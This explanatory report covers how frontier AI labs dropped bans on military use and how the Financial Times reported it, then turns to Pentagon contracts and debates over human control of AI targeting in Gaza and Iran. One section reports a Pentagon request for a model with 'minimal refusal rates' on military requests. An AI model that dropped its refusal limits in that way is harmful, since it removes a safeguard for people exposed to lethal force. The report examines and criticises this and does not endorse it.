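# Financial Times reporting on AI companies' military and defence work

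## How AI companies dropped their bans on military use, and how the FT covers them

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. At the start of 2024, all four had written rules that kept their AI out of some or all military work. By the middle of 2025, all but Meta had signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Most of the rules that changed were usage policies, a company's published terms on what customers may do with its models. The Financial Times (FT) covered the reversal in news reports, editorials, columns and guest articles.

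The FT is a London business daily founded in 1888. The Japanese media group Nikkei bought it from Pearson in 2015 for £844mn. It had 1.48 million paying readers in 2024, 1.35 million of them digital subscribers, according to the journalism trade publication Press Gazette. Most of its articles are behind a paywall, so non-subscribers mainly read them in licensed reprints, in English in the Irish Times and in Spanish in Argentina's El Cronista, or learn about them from other outlets.

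Only the FT View, the unsigned editorial, states the newspaper's own opinion. Staff reporters write the news reports and the Big Reads, which are long reported features. Staff columnists and guest contributors from outside the paper write under their own names and speak for themselves. *Why Big Tech's push into military AI matters* (Guyer, 2025) is a typical guest article. Guyer runs a programme at the Institute for Global Affairs, a research body at the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the article's call for more scrutiny of technology companies is his view, not the FT's.

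### The FT's tie to OpenAI

The FT has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, one of the main companies in this story. On 29 April 2024 the FT announced a licensing agreement, set out in OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT can show users attributed summaries and quotes from FT articles, with links, and the two companies agreed to develop AI products for FT readers. The FT had already bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the corporate version, for all its employees. Tobitt (2024) reported in *FT becomes first UK newsbrand to announce licensing deal with OpenAI* that the licence covers current articles as well as the archive, which OpenAI may use for training. OpenAI did not disclose what it pays.

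The FT also has a smaller tie to Anthropic. A month before the OpenAI deal, it released a test version of Ask FT, a subscriber search tool that ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Verge's *Financial Times signs licensing deal with OpenAI*.

The FT's editor, Roula Khalaf, promised in May 2023 that the paper would be "transparent, within the FT and with our readers" about AI, and would log newsroom experiments in an internal register. That promise, which Tobitt quotes, concerns the newsroom's use of AI tools, not how the paper should label a news story about a company that pays it. The Next Web, a technology site the FT then owned, did disclose that ownership in the first sentence of its story *OpenAI to train LLMs on Financial Times content* (2024).

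The licence fee from OpenAI is a good reason for the FT to include a disclosure line, but it is weak evidence that the paper's coverage is soft. Fourteen months after the deal, the FT printed Guyer's article, which objected that OpenAI had taken on military work "with so little public scrutiny". The Intercept, which has done the most to expose OpenAI's policy changes, has a commercial dispute with the company. It sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and it discloses the lawsuit in its coverage.

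### Google's retreat in 2018

The bans grew out of a staff revolt at Google. Maven, now the Pentagon's AI-assisted intelligence and targeting system, began as a project to analyse drone footage. Google signed a contract to supply AI tools for it in September 2017, and the technology site Gizmodo revealed the company's role in March 2018. Fortune (2018), drawing on reporting by Gizmodo and the New York Times, wrote that more than 3,000 employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never "build warfare technology", and that about a dozen resigned.

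On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019. Gizmodo reported the news first, and Fortune ran Bloomberg's account of the meeting as *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Intercept (2018) found that Google executives had described Maven as a $9mn contract, while the company expected the work to grow to $250mn a year. Palantir, a data-analytics company that works for governments, took over the work.

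That same month Google published AI principles with a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out weapons and any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

This was much less than the petitioners had asked for. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also narrowed the rule. Google had always said its Maven software was for "non-offensive" uses, such as identifying objects in drone video. If that description was right, Maven itself might not have broken the rule Google wrote in response to it.

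### OpenAI, January 2024

OpenAI's original ban was blunter. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy forbade activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the policy, removing "military and warfare" and telling customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example.

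OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed it by comparing the two versions. Asked about the change, spokesperson Niko Felix said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". Felix declined to say whether that rule covered all military use, but later explained by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission" and was planning cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

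The new policy still forbade soldiers to use ChatGPT to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property, but what it permitted was less clear. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the emphasis had moved from safety to legality, and much warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower word "weapons" left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as nobody defined its role as weapons development. She called that distinction disingenuous because command and control systems are part of the weapon.

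Within a year OpenAI had a partnership with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. In June 2025 it received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200mn for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains". Guyer wrote about this contract in the FT. The article reported nothing new about the policy, but argued that companies had presented military work as "the new patriotism" without first discussing whether they should do it at all. Guyer compared the contract with OpenAI's deal with the toymaker Mattel, announced the same month, which came with an age limit.

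### Meta and Anthropic, November 2024

Meta announced its change itself, so no newspaper broke the story. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company was making Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, available to US agencies and contractors working on national security. Meta's acceptable use policy banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries". Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to that policy, so the ban still applied to everyone Meta had not exempted.

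Such a ban may have little effect, since anyone can copy the model. Deccan Herald had also reported that Chinese researchers built a military AI model on Llama.

Meta's named partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, and the intended uses ranged from logistics to tracking terrorists' finances. Another partner, Scale AI, made a version of Llama called Defense Llama, which helps users plan military operations and study an adversary's weak points. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, a newsletter article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported these details and covered Meta's move and Anthropic's together.

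Anthropic had begun to allow some intelligence work earlier in 2024. In November it announced with Palantir and Amazon that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's platform, on Amazon's servers. The agencies would have Claude read through files, spot trends in very large datasets and inform officials' decisions. Anthropic still prohibited the use of Claude to develop weapons or mount cyberattacks. Later that month, Hays (2024) wrote in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all declared military work "fine". That is too simple, because each company had loosened its rules in a different way.

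Hays better explains why the companies dropped their bans within a year of one another. Generative AI had cost its developers hundreds of billions of dollars and they needed revenue, while the Pentagon had paid AI companies close to $1bn in two years. A venture capitalist told Hays that executives' attitudes began to shift after the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay in 2022 presenting defence work as a service to the national interest. Companies also had less reason to fear staff protests like the one that forced Google out of Maven, because layoffs across the industry had discouraged them.

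### Google, February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its entire list of applications that it would not pursue. The list was still on its website on 30 January, according to the Washington Post report *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Reports disagree about who noticed first. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Zeff, 2025) credited Bloomberg, whose story relied on screenshots of the old page and ran in The Boston Globe as *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Weatherbed, at The Verge, credited the Washington Post, and nobody credited the FT.

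The replacement text, as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". These are meant to keep its work in line with what users want, the company's responsibilities to society and "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law. The 2018 version ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened international law. Compliance with it is now one of several aims of Google's procedures, and the principles no longer name any application, including weapons, that the company will refuse to build.

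Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. Hassabis said soon afterwards that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them". Axios reported that he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh the trade-offs. He was vouching for the people who would decide, whereas the 2018 list had committed Google to a particular decision.

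The FT's contribution came a year later, during the first large test of the new principles. In April 2026 Google agreed to give the Pentagon classified access to its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", as quoted by The Next Web. Employees protested again, but this time management did not back down. The FT reported on a memo to staff from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. According to Value the Markets, a financial news site, Scott Kupor, who runs the US government's personnel office, cited the FT's article on X and said this was a "very different response" from the one over Maven. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, drew the same comparison and judged that the employees' leverage now looked limited.

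### Sarah Shoker's criticism

Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in June 2025, was asked for feedback on these policies. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* (2026), published in late February 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, she wrote that frontier labs have no coherent policies on military use. She argued that the policies "are vague and often change", and that this suits the companies' leaders because it preserves their "optionality", their freedom to decide later.

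Shoker's best example is a drone trial. Bloomberg had reported that month that a Pentagon trial for building drone swarms was using OpenAI's open models, and an OpenAI spokesperson answered that any such use would have to comply with the usage policy. The model's task was to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. The policy forbids this if it counts as helping to build a weapon, but allows it if the model can be considered separately from the drones it instructs. Shoker thought the text supported either reading, the same gap Suchman had pointed to two years earlier.

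Shoker found the same problem in OpenAI's newest promises. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 27 February that the Pentagon had accepted the company's red lines, the uses it refuses to allow. Shoker asked whether OpenAI had instead accepted the Pentagon's. One red line barred the use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker stressed the word "direct", and expected the company to accept a role for its models inside such a system as long as they did not direct it.

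Shoker says that the post gives her own opinions and draws only on public reporting, so her account of the motive is an informed inference. Anyone can check the charge that the policies are vague and often change by reading the published texts. All four companies loosened their policies between January 2024 and February 2025.

OpenAI has not answered Shoker by name. Its closest reply is a statement from its spokesperson Nate Evans in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), published that September. Evans said that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, and that the signed agreement contains the same restrictions: no mass domestic surveillance, no high-stakes automated decisions, and no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The statement did not define "direct", the verb Shoker had queried. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's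 xAI, whose contracts The Intercept had also obtained, did not comment. The contract amendment that OpenAI signed in February has a section headed "System Oversight", which might show how the limits are enforced, but the government redacted all of it before releasing the document.

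## The case for supplying the military, and the deals the FT reported

The labs dropped their bans on military work partly because they needed customers. Defenders of that work also have an argument that does not depend on revenue. The FT reported an early form of it in 2023, before OpenAI rewrote its policy, in an article that the Irish Times reprinted as *How Silicon Valley is helping the Pentagon in the AI arms race*.

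Supporters of supplying the military argue that technology companies now make better military technology than the prime contractors, the large arms companies such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing that hold main contracts directly with the Pentagon. The Pentagon struggles to buy this technology because its purchasing is slow and favours existing suppliers. They also argue that China moves faster, so democracies need their best technology companies to supply their armed forces if they want to keep up.

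Steve Blank, a technology veteran who helped found a national security centre at Stanford University, told the FT that the US military was "dependent on commercial tech to win a war" but was not organised to deal with it. He compared China to Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, on a good day, to Detroit. The main evidence was the war in Ukraine, where SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had supplied the internet service that Ukraine's forces relied on. Mike Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said the war involved more commercial technology than any other conflict.

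A more specific complaint was that the Pentagon allocates money through a planning system that dates from the 1960s and suits tanks and aircraft parts better than software. Start-ups needed about two years to win a serious contract, and many ran out of money in that period, which the industry calls the "valley of death". Thomas Tull, a billionaire investor, said their technology was obsolete by the time they won one. Palantir and SpaceX had each sued the Pentagon for the right to compete. The 100 largest venture-funded defence start-ups had raised $42bn from investors and earned between $2bn and $5bn from government contracts.

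The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* sets out a longer history, as told by Palantir's executives. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, invited arms executives to dinner at the Pentagon and told them to expect deep cuts. The mergers that followed reduced dozens of firms to five. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, dates the split between commercial innovation and defence to that dinner. Christian Brose, now chief strategy officer at Anduril, described soldiers juggling a dozen chat windows and copying information by hand from one machine to another, which was slow and led to mistakes. Trae Stephens, an Anduril co-founder, also makes a moral argument that investment in defence technology helps "deter unnecessary wars".

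It is hard to dispute that commercial technology is ahead in language models, since the most capable ones come from frontier labs, not arms companies. The complaint that the military buys too slowly is weaker. The FT reported that some start-ups had lost contracts because they had not secured their own systems or trained their models on military data, and one veteran investor warned that there were "a lot of tourists in this space". Some of the delay founders complain about therefore comes from checks the military has good reason to make. Most of the people the FT quoted in favour of faster buying were also founders or investors who would profit from it.

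### The Palantir and Anduril consortium

In late December 2024 the FT reported that Palantir and Anduril were in talks with about a dozen competitors to form a consortium that would compete with the prime contractors by bidding jointly for US government work. The Irish Times carried the story in full as *Palantir partners with leading defence and tech companies*. The FT named four of the competitors: SpaceX, OpenAI, Scale AI and Saronic, which builds autonomous ships. The group planned to announce "as early as January" that it had reached agreements with a number of companies.

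The FT attributed this to "several people with knowledge of the matter". It quoted or paraphrased two people involved in the project, one of whom said, "We are working together to provide a new generation of defence contractors." Nobody spoke on the record. Anduril, OpenAI and Scale AI declined to comment, and Palantir, SpaceX and Saronic did not respond.

The companies were seeking a larger share of the US defence budget, which the FT put at $850bn. Palantir already had a market value of $169bn, more than Lockheed Martin's, after its shares rose 300 per cent in a year. SpaceX was valued at $350bn, OpenAI at $157bn and Anduril at $14bn.

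Part of this was already public. On 6 December Palantir and Anduril had announced a "new consortium" in *Anduril and Palantir to Accelerate AI Capabilities for National Security*. Anduril's Lattice software would collect data from sensors, vehicles and weapons, and Palantir's platform would prepare the data for training AI. The companies said they expected to bring in other partners, and Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Teams With Anduril to Speed Adoption of AI in Defense* (2024) reported the invitation the same day. The FT added the names, the joint bidding and the date.

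The wider group does not appear to have announced itself, in January 2025 or since. What went ahead was a series of smaller arrangements, most of them between Palantir and Anduril:

- In April 2025 Reuters reported that SpaceX was bidding with Palantir and Anduril for key parts of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. CTV News' *Musk's SpaceX is frontrunner to build Trump's Golden Dome missile shield* carried the story, which relied on six unnamed people. Musk called it untrue, and Fortune (2025) quoted an earlier post in which he wrote that SpaceX had "not tried to bid for any contract in this regard".
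- In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril, with Palantir as a member, $99.6mn to build a prototype command-and-control system, as Defense News (2025) reported.
- In March 2026 the two companies were working together on Golden Dome's software, according to Molinelli (2026), in *Anduril and Palantir reported to be leading on GOLDEN DOME software*.
- In September 2026 the Army signed contracts with them worth $192mn for eight TITAN trucks, which gather and process targeting intelligence. Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026) reported the deal.

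These arrangements do not include OpenAI, Scale AI or Saronic. Palantir later listed Saronic as a customer for its manufacturing software, but that did not make them bidding partners. The newcomers also did not displace the prime contractors. Ars Technica's *This is who's developing Golden Dome's orbital interceptors* (2026) reports that the Space Force named 12 companies working on the interceptors, listing Anduril and SpaceX separately, alongside Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon.

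The FT's story is credible as a report of talks, which the announcement of 6 December makes plausible. The FT wrote "in talks" and "as early as", so it did not promise a result. But the story was a poor guide to what would happen, and readers who heard about it second-hand could easily have thought the group was settled. Responsible Statecraft's *New monopoly?* described the companies as already forming a consortium and accused them of planning to collude when they should compete. That criticism assumed too much about the deal, but it is awkward for the companies' argument that they objected to an uncompetitive market while discussing joint bids with about a dozen competitors.

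### What OpenAI agreed to do with Anduril

OpenAI had one actual agreement with a member of the proposed group. On 4 December 2024, it and Anduril announced a partnership on defence against drones. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) reproduces their statement. The partnership aimed to improve systems that "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, then help combine urgent information quickly to reduce human operators' workload and give them a clearer picture of what was happening.

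An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One (2024) that the models would give operators "the information they need to make better decisions". In that description, the models assist a person who decides whether to fire. The joint statement is less clear, because "respond" could cover anything from recommending a shot to taking it, and the companies did not define it. They limited the purpose to protecting US and allied personnel from air attack and made a general promise of "robust oversight".

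The companies also wrote that they would "explore" how the models could help. The FT went further in its consortium story, reporting that Anduril had "combined" its counter-drone systems with OpenAI's models to work on government contracts. It is unclear how much of this reached the field. In October 2025 the Army chose Anduril to supply fire control for its counter-drone defences (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*), but the award is not evidence that OpenAI's models are in the product.

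Altman and Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, both justified the deal as protective. In their statement, the companies also linked it to competition with China, writing that if the US "cedes ground", it risks losing a technological edge to adversaries who do not share its commitment to democracy. A frontier lab had now joined those making the 2023 argument.

### The $200mn contracts

Six months later the Pentagon began buying from the frontier labs directly. OpenAI received its contract in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs on 14 July. The Pentagon's AI office announced in CDAO (2025) that each contract had "a $200M ceiling" and that the department was taking a "commercial-first approach". All four are "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. The office cited the speed of the awards as proof that it could keep up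 with the technology, so it had listened to the start-ups' complaint on this point.

The figures news reports often gave for these contracts, $200mn each and $800mn in total, are ceilings, meaning the most the Pentagon may spend. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon would spend the full $800mn only if it took up every option on all four contracts, which nobody had guaranteed.

The Pentagon initially committed about 1 per cent of that. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the entry for OpenAI's agreement in a database of government contracts, lists $1,999,998 as the sum legally committed at the time of the award. By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its listed potential value by one dollar. HigherGov gives the same initial sum for Anthropic in an entry last changed in August 2025, and EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M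 DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) gives it for Google. The fourth notice names AIQ Phase, but the award is almost certainly xAI's because its number comes directly after the other three. EnvZone lists $1,999,998 for that award too. Together the four initial commitments come to just under $8mn, against ceilings of $800mn.

Even an obligation is only a commitment to pay, so the companies may have received less. They could also have received more, if the Pentagon has paid for later work under agreements that these entries leave out. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since agreed to put their models on classified networks, and the price of that work is not public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that other transaction agreements do not appear in USA Spending, the usual public database, and that government auditors have repeatedly found the Pentagon's own records of them incomplete.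 The same article counts $5.8bn that the Pentagon earmarked in one fiscal year for nine AI companies, but these include firms that only own large stakes in the contract winners, so the total does not show what the four labs earned from these contracts.

### The companies' descriptions and the contract records

In June 2025 OpenAI described its contract mainly as office work. In *Introducing OpenAI for Government*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would help the Pentagon "transform its administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and "proactive cyber defense". The Pentagon's notice had named both warfighting and enterprise work, but OpenAI's post omitted warfighting. Anthropic was vaguer but closer to the notice, promising prototypes that "advance U.S. national security".

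The contracts were not public until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under all four agreements, the labs were to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting and automated decisions.

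The labs had also agreed to do more than supply software. The Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would advise on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of upcoming models and join its officials in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers who "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

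Anyone who relied on OpenAI's post would have expected the company to supply office software, but the contract provided for a partner in military planning. This does not make the post false. Its examples may all be real projects, and it did mention "custom models for national security".

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, draws a stronger conclusion, telling The Intercept that the labs claim firm red lines on autonomous weapons after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". The passage The Intercept quotes does not quite support this. It lists autonomous systems among the areas in which the labs would refine their models, along with cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. An autonomous system may be a weapon, a supply vehicle or a surveillance drone. The government redacted many of the pages that could settle the matter.

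The most serious dispute is over the phrase "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the phrase appeared in one version of OpenAI's contract, which called for a model that would seldom decline a military request. If OpenAI had signed that version, its claim that its tools refuse uses that cross its red lines would be much harder to believe.

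OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the pages were drafts the government had released by mistake. OpenAI's spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the release was labelled "draft". A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also told The Intercept that the document was the signed version.

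The Pentagon's lawyers withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and said that the department needed more time to investigate, according to a Chinese account of Biddle's article, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令"拒绝率最低"* (2026). That account adds that OpenAI agreed to the version containing the phrase in a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, later said that the phrase was in no current contract with OpenAI. His statement would also be true if the two sides had agreed to the phrase on 6 February and replaced it in the amendment three weeks later.

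Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses requests. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed, and publishing the signed contract with the clause on refusals unredacted would settle the question.

### The objection that the motive is money

Critics suspect that the talk of democracy disguises an ordinary search for customers. In a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, writes that the new defence culture favours whatever makes Silicon Valley's investors "enormously rich". Roberto González, a professor at San José State University, compared the boom to a California Gold Rush funded by taxpayers. The FT also led its consortium story with commerce, reporting that the companies were out "to grab a bigger slice" of the defence budget.

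The companies answer that they believe in the work. Altman said in April 2025 that OpenAI's people "have to and are proud to and really want to" take part in national security (Newsio, 2025). The Pentagon contract was small relative to OpenAI's revenue, which gives this some support. In June 2025 that revenue was running at $10bn a year (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal*, 2025). At that rate, the Pentagon's initial $2mn equalled less than two hours' revenue, and the full $200mn about a week's. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and offered American governments at every level free licences and half-price usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026).

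A small first payment is poor evidence about motive, though, because large and steady payments begin with production, after the prototype stage. Since 2016 the Pentagon has been able to turn a successful prototype agreement into a production contract without another round of competition. Palantir shows how much that can be worth, with defence revenue that grew by an average of 50 per cent a year over a decade. Maven, which the Pentagon now runs on Palantir's software, has become a permanent programme with long-term funding. A lab with that prospect has good commercial reasons to accept $2mn, or to give licences away.

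Defence is Palantir and Anduril's business, and their executives say openly that they believe in it, so the question of whether profit or conviction motivates them hardly arises. The two motives are harder to separate at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have other customers and could do without the military. Neither motive settles whether the armed forces need the technology, and a company with something to sell can still be right about China. But because these companies have an interest in the sale, their word is not enough on how urgent the need is or what their contracts contain.

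## The case for limits on AI in weapons and war

In a June 2025 guest article on OpenAI's first Pentagon contract, Guyer argued that if a seller's word is not enough, someone else has to check it. He wrote that military use of everyday apps had "in effect become a given". He thought the companies had helped bring this about by telling stories about how much their technology had done for Israel and Ukraine in their wars.

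In November 2025 the FT took up the question of what people scrutinising military AI should object to. It did so in The State of AI, a weekly newsletter it launched that month with MIT Technology Review (Roush, 2025, *FT and MIT Tech Review partner on AI newsletter*). In one edition Helen Warrell, an FT investigations reporter who used to edit its defence coverage, debated AI in war with James O'Donnell, who reports on AI for MIT Technology Review.

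### Warrell and O'Donnell's exchange

Warrell wrote that armed forces currently use AI for planning and logistics, cyber warfare (including espionage and information operations), and targeting. She said none of these uses involves full autonomy, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Anthony King, who directs a strategy and security institute at the University of Exeter, did not expect a fully automated war. He thought AI would give commanders a better understanding of the battlefield but would not replace them.

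Targeting is the most controversial of these uses. Ukrainian troops use AI to steer drones past Russian jamming. In Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender helped to identify about 37,000 people as suspected militants and potential targets. That figure is not a count of people Israel attacked or killed. Warrell accepted that Lavender could repeat the biases in its data, but pointed out that soldiers have biases too. One Israeli intelligence officer had said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier in mourning.

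Warrell also presented the case against new rules. Keith Dear, a former British officer who runs the forecasting company Cassi AI, thinks existing law is more than sufficient. In his view, a commander makes sure that nothing in the training data could make the system misbehave, deploys it once confident, and is then responsible for whatever goes wrong. Warrell wondered whether some of the opposition to military AI was really opposition to war.

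O'Donnell replied that some critics doubt that more precise targeting saves lives. He asked whether drone strikes, once they became cheap in Afghanistan, reduced the carnage or just bought more destruction per dollar. Other critics know war well and object to the technology itself. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who is now an engineering professor at George Mason University, has warned that large language models are prone to huge mistakes in military settings. The usual answer is that a person checks the output, but O'Donnell asked how one person could check a conclusion that a model had drawn from thousands of inputs.

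By the end their views were close. Warrell agreed that the companies' promises deserved scepticism, and worried that a fast, secret arms race would prevent proper debate. But they did not settle whether a human who approves each strike controls it, or whether AI targeting reduces civilian deaths.

### Approval and control

Sarah O'Connor, an FT associate editor, cast doubt on the idea that humans can keep control of AI in her column of 17 March 2026, "Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI". She compared soldiers with office staff who supervise AI agents. Her weekly column is about work, according to *The real risk of AI*, an interview in the magazine Engelsberg Ideas.

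The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines*, an article by the AI governance specialist Kay Firth-Butterfield, describes much of O'Connor's column. O'Connor objected to a debate that divides weapons into fully autonomous ones and ones under "human control", as if the second label settled the matter. O'Connor concluded that "the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its clear absence". A system that leaves the final decision to a person can still multiply the number of targets that person is given. When the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, shrinks from hours to minutes or seconds, it is doubtful how much control the person has.

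This claim is strong, but it has a sensible basis. A nominal reviewer lets everyone assume that somebody is checking each strike. If they knew that no human would review it, they would have to make the weapon safe in some other way, by testing it or limiting where it can go.

Firth-Butterfield adds that people tend to favour a machine's suggestion even when they have correct information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. She also cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who has described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Dear's rule works if the commander can find out what the system is likely to get wrong. Otherwise, the commander takes the blame for errors they had little control over.

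Lavender shows how little checking human approval can involve. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which revealed the system in April 2024, reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Its sources said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. On 37,000 people, that would be roughly 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli military disputes this account and says its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", as quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). That reply does not address the complaint, because an analyst can make the final decision and still spend only 20 seconds on it.

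In some cases, a human did stop a mistake. The investor Reid Hoffman, whom Firth-Butterfield quotes, points to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Petrov had his own reason to doubt the warning, because an American attack made no sense to him, and that independence seems to be what matters. Human review is a real check when the reviewer has separate information and enough time to use it. Someone who sees only the system's own summary can catch a clumsy error but will probably miss a plausible one.

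### Maven in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested these arguments on a much larger scale. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Experts estimated that this was about twice the scale of the 2003 "Shock and Awe" assault on Iraq.

Maven's general role is well established. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A human officer reviews its recommendations, then authorises a strike or sends the target up for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity, a peace research site. Maven also included Anthropic's Claude, which put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. The Washington Post, quoted in The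 Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, called this Claude's first use in major war operations.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, gave the Pentagon's answer to worries about control. He confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", without naming any, and said that the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nobody has produced evidence that any strike in Iran went ahead without human approval. King's prediction has held so far, since even this campaign was not fully automated.

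The number of targets per day is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each one. A thousand in a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but many officers work at once, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, gave a better sense of the continuing pace in remarks to CBS News that The Innovator also carried. He said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and hitting most of them, with a turnaround that could be under four hours. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets or what each reviewer could see, and without that information one can't judge how good the approvals were.

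In *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, Jones and Kinsella (2026) place AI in a long line of technologies that armed forces adopted to strike faster. Faster tools can also raise expectations of the people using them. Noah Sylvia, who studies military AI at the think-tank RUSI, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

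### The FT View and the limits it called for

On 13 March, thirteen days into the war, the FT published an FT View editorial headed "Iran and the rising perils of AI in warfare", according to QOSHE, a site that lists newspapers' opinion articles. The summary line in the listing is "Limits on the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems are urgent".

A limit on autonomous weapons would not by itself have restrained Maven, which recommends targets to people. O'Connor's column addressed this gap four days later. One can want a rule for weapons that choose their own targets and still think that human approval is a poor safeguard for systems that only recommend them.

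American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Pentagon directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How strict this requirement is depends on how commanders interpret "appropriate". One might be satisfied with a glance at a target, while another might insist on fresh satellite images.

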